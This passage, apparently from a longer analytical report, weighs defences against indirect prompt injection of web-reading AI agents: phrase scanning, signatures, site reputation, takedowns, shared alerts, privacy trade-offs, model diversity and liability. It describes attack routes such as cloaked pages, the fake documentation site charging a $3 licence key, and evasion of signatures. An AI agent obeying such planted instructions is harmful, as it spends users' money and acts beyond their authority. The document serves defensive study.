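A defender could also look for injections before any agent reads them, but this takes a lot of computing. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari and colleagues searched for phrases because machine-learning detectors would have needed too much computing to run on more than a billion pages. Even so, collecting and processing about half of one monthly archive took four weeks on 50 parallel workers. If an attacker's page gets most of its readers in the first few days, a scan that slow would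 finish too late to protect most of them.

A company would spend less by scanning only the pages its agents open. It could check a popular page once and reuse the result until the page changed, so the cost per agent would fall as more agents read the page.

Signatures, which are patterns taken from known attacks, could catch most of the confirmed instances, since 54 of the 363 templates account for 95% of them. Another 144 templates appeared only once. The instances were found by searching for known phrases, so the 95% figure doesn't show how much a filter would miss. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Signatures would probably do worse against attackers who had money at stake and a reason to avoid familiar wording.

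Phrase-matching filters also flag many innocent pages. In the Common Crawl part of the study, 999 hosts had at least one matching phrase, but the team confirmed injections on only 285. A filter that blocked every host with a match would have blocked 714 harmless ones. Google had the same problem, since most of the text its early searches found was in research papers, security articles and other material about prompt injection. Unit 42's report is particularly hard to classify because it quotes real attacks and also addresses AI readers directly.

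Removing only the suspicious passage from a page would reduce the harm from a false alarm. However, a security researcher's agent may need that exact passage.

A scanner can also miss an injection if the site shows agents a different page. Franklin and colleagues warn that requiring agents to identify themselves would make this easier for attackers. A company that runs agents can avoid much of the problem by scanning the copy its own agent received, which an outside scanner can't access. It could also compare that copy with what an ordinary browser receives, but many sites vary their pages by country, language or account, so a difference is weak evidence of an attack on its own.

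### Reputation, removal and shared alerts

Franklin and colleagues suggest scoring websites by their record of hosting malicious content. This can help because injections tend to cluster on the same sites. Affected hosts in Common Crawl averaged 42 instances each, and the most found on any host in the study was 2,180. One confirmed injection is therefore a good reason to check the rest of a site.

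The score is less useful for a new site, which has no record. It can also be unfair to a site that hosts other people's material. About a fifth of the live instances were in such material. Giving a whole jobs site a low score because of one advert would hurt every honest employer on it. If scores depend on reports from agents or users, an attacker could use many fake identities to damage a competitor. Franklin and colleagues describe a similar attack on navigation apps, in which fake vehicles send false traffic data.

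Platforms, package registries and search engines can reduce an artifact's reach by removing or delisting it. If a page's readings were spread evenly over a week, removing it after one day would prevent six-sevenths of them. But agents that read on a fixed schedule, as Moltbook's do, leave much less time to act. Copies can also survive in a search index, a company's knowledge base or an agent's memory, or on users' computers, where the compromised version of AWS's coding extension remained.

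Unlike limits on an agent's actions, removal and reputation can also deal with a page that only makes false claims, such as the kettle seller's invented warranty. But the platform then has to decide what is true, which is harder than recognising a hidden command. No platform or registry seems to have published figures on how quickly it removes injections or how many agents this protects.

Sharing alerts between companies would extend central visibility beyond one company's agents. Suppose ten agents, two from each of five companies, try to make the same unwanted payment, and each company waits for three matching attempts before it acts. No company sees more than two, so all ten payments go through. If the companies pooled their reports, the third attempt would meet the threshold, and they could stop that payment and the seven after it.

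Companies currently learn of attacks on each other's agents mostly from public reports. Gavish writes that Google tracks and reproduces attacks disclosed elsewhere, and Google promises to keep sharing what it learns, but neither describes an automatic alert to competitors. An alert system would need a way to withdraw false alerts quickly, because a single one could cut a site off from every participating company's agents. Its designers would also have to quote injections carefully, since an agent that read an alert might obey the injection in it.

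### What central visibility costs in privacy

To find a match, Amazon has to receive sound from people's homes. Schönherr and colleagues studied the related check that Amazon's servers run on possible wake words, and found that an Echo uploaded at least one to two seconds of sound even when the servers rejected the wake word. The speaker also periodically uploaded a record of which fingerprints it had matched. The researchers warn that someone could combine these records with matches in the cloud to build a profile of what a household watches, but they do not show that Amazon does this.

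A record of what someone's agent reads could reveal much more, such as pages about an illness, a divorce lawyer's site or private email. Replacing page addresses with scrambled codes would help only a little, because anyone with a list of public pages can compute their codes and look for matches.

A company can protect users' privacy more easily when defending against known artifacts than when looking for new ones. For known artifacts, it can send each agent a list of bad pages, and the agent can check pages against the list on the user's device without telling the company which ones the user opens. To discover a new artifact, the company needs some information from many users. It could keep only records of blocked or unusual actions and the pages that came just before them, and delete the rest. This would find fewer attacks than a full log, but for a personal assistant it seems better than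 keeping everyone's reading history.

### Many models or the most robust one

Using several models can keep one artifact from working on every agent, but adding a weaker model raises the average failure rate. The table gives a rough comparison based on results from TRAP, the test of browser agents described earlier. It assumes that every copy of a model responds the same way to each of the 630 combinations of task and injection.

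| Models in use | Average share of agents that fail | Combinations that fool every agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 only | 12.7% | 80 |
| Half GPT-5, half Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 16.5% | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 only | 20.3% | 128 |

Moving from GPT-5 alone to an even mixture would raise the average failure rate by almost a third and prevent only eight of the 80 total failures. On these figures, a company worried about readable text on webpages should choose the more robust model rather than a mixture. Current models may share more or fewer weaknesses than those tested.

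Running agents on different models helps more against altered images and recordings, which usually work only on the model they were prepared for and its close relatives. If half the agents used a second, unrelated model, roughly half would be safe from any one altered file. Variety also helps more when the harm depends on many agents acting together. If a false headline makes half of all trading agents sell, the market may absorb the sales, but it might not if they all sell. For thousands of separate small thefts, the total matters more than whether they happen at once, so reducing the average loss per agent is usually better than adding variety.

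A company could instead have a second model approve each action, so that an attack has to fool both. TRAP suggests this would help little if both models read the same page, since 72 of the 80 combinations that fooled GPT-5 also fooled Claude. Chrome's checking model isn't shown the page, which may protect an agent better than using a checking model from a different company.

### Declaring content meant for AI

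Franklin and colleagues propose web standards that would let sites declare which content they intend for AI systems, and ways to verify it. Some sites already do this informally with llms.txt files and special headers. A common standard could make scanning easier, because an instruction outside the declared section would look more suspicious. It could also help a site separate its own guidance from visitors' comments.

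A declaration can't show that an instruction is safe, because the attacker may own the site. The fake Python documentation site could have declared its $3 licence key as official guidance for agents. Verification would confirm who published the text, but the publisher would still have only the authority over a visiting agent that the user had granted.

A mark that tells a machine to ignore something is safer to trust than one that makes agents more willing to follow a page, because an attacker gains little by faking it. Alexa adverts may have carried such a mark. According to a Bloomberg report quoted in Language Log, a Reddit user noticed that the adverts had weakened sound in one range of frequencies. When the user weakened the same range in a recording of the wake word, an Echo did not wake. Language Log found no sign of this method in Amazon's 2018 Super Bowl advert, so Amazon may have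 stopped using it, if it ever did.

### Who pays for the harm

It isn't settled who is responsible when an injected instruction makes an agent break the law or lose money. According to The Decoder, Franklin and colleagues call this an "accountability gap" and say responsibility could fall on the agent's operator, the model provider, or the website's owner. They want future regulation to distinguish content that misleads an agent by accident from traps built to attack it.

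The $3 licence key shows why this is hard. The person who wrote the page is the most obvious one to blame, but may be anonymous or in another country. The operator might have given the agent a payment card with no spending limit, and the model provider might have known that its model sometimes obeys such pages. If someone else had planted the text on an honest site, the site's owner might not have known. In the Connecticut case, the court could punish the author because he was a party to the lawsuit, but a victim on the open web is usually not in a lawsuit with the author.

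Broadcast attacks also spread the loss across many people, so each loses little. Few people would sue over $3, even if 100,000 others had lost the same amount. If providers had to refund such losses, they would bear the whole $300,000 and have a reason to look for the pattern across their users. But making them pay for everything could leave operators with little reason to limit what their agents can spend. It might work better to make the provider pay unless the operator ignored a basic precaution, but this rule would be hard to apply without records of what the agent read.

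### The defences compared

A defence that halves reach and another that halves compliance would together cut exposure to a quarter, provided they fail on different artifacts. They may not, because signature filters mostly catch familiar templates, which strong models usually resist anyway. A filter could therefore remove most of the injections on the web and hardly change the number of agents harmed.

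| Defence | What it stops | Evidence | Cost | Term of the exposure product it lowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the model: training, markers, warnings and detectors | Many injected instructions, wherever they come from | A repeated warning cut attack success from 58.2% to 14.3% in INFUSE | Some loss of ordinary work, and false alarms from detectors | Compliance rate; detectors lower the share whose input keeps the instruction |
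| Limits on action: permissions, confirmation, separation and data tracking | Harmful actions the task doesn't need, even if the model is fooled | CaMeL cut attack success from 30.7% to zero in a test with GPT-4o-mini | Completed tasks fell from 63.5% to 30.0% in the same test; users approve prompts by habit | Share with the needed permission and no effective check |
| At the source: signatures, reputation and removal | Artifacts that someone has already found, including some false claims | 54 templates cover 95% of the instances in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, but nobody has measured the effect on agents | Harmless pages blocked, and constant updating | Share that read the artifact; signatures lower the share whose input keeps the instruction |
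| Across many agents: live matching and shared alerts | Repeats of an attack after the first few victims | Amazon's estimate of as many as 80–90% of devices, for sound only | Loss of privacy, and no protection for the first victims | Share with the needed permission and no effective check; alerts that lead to removal also lower the share that read the artifact |
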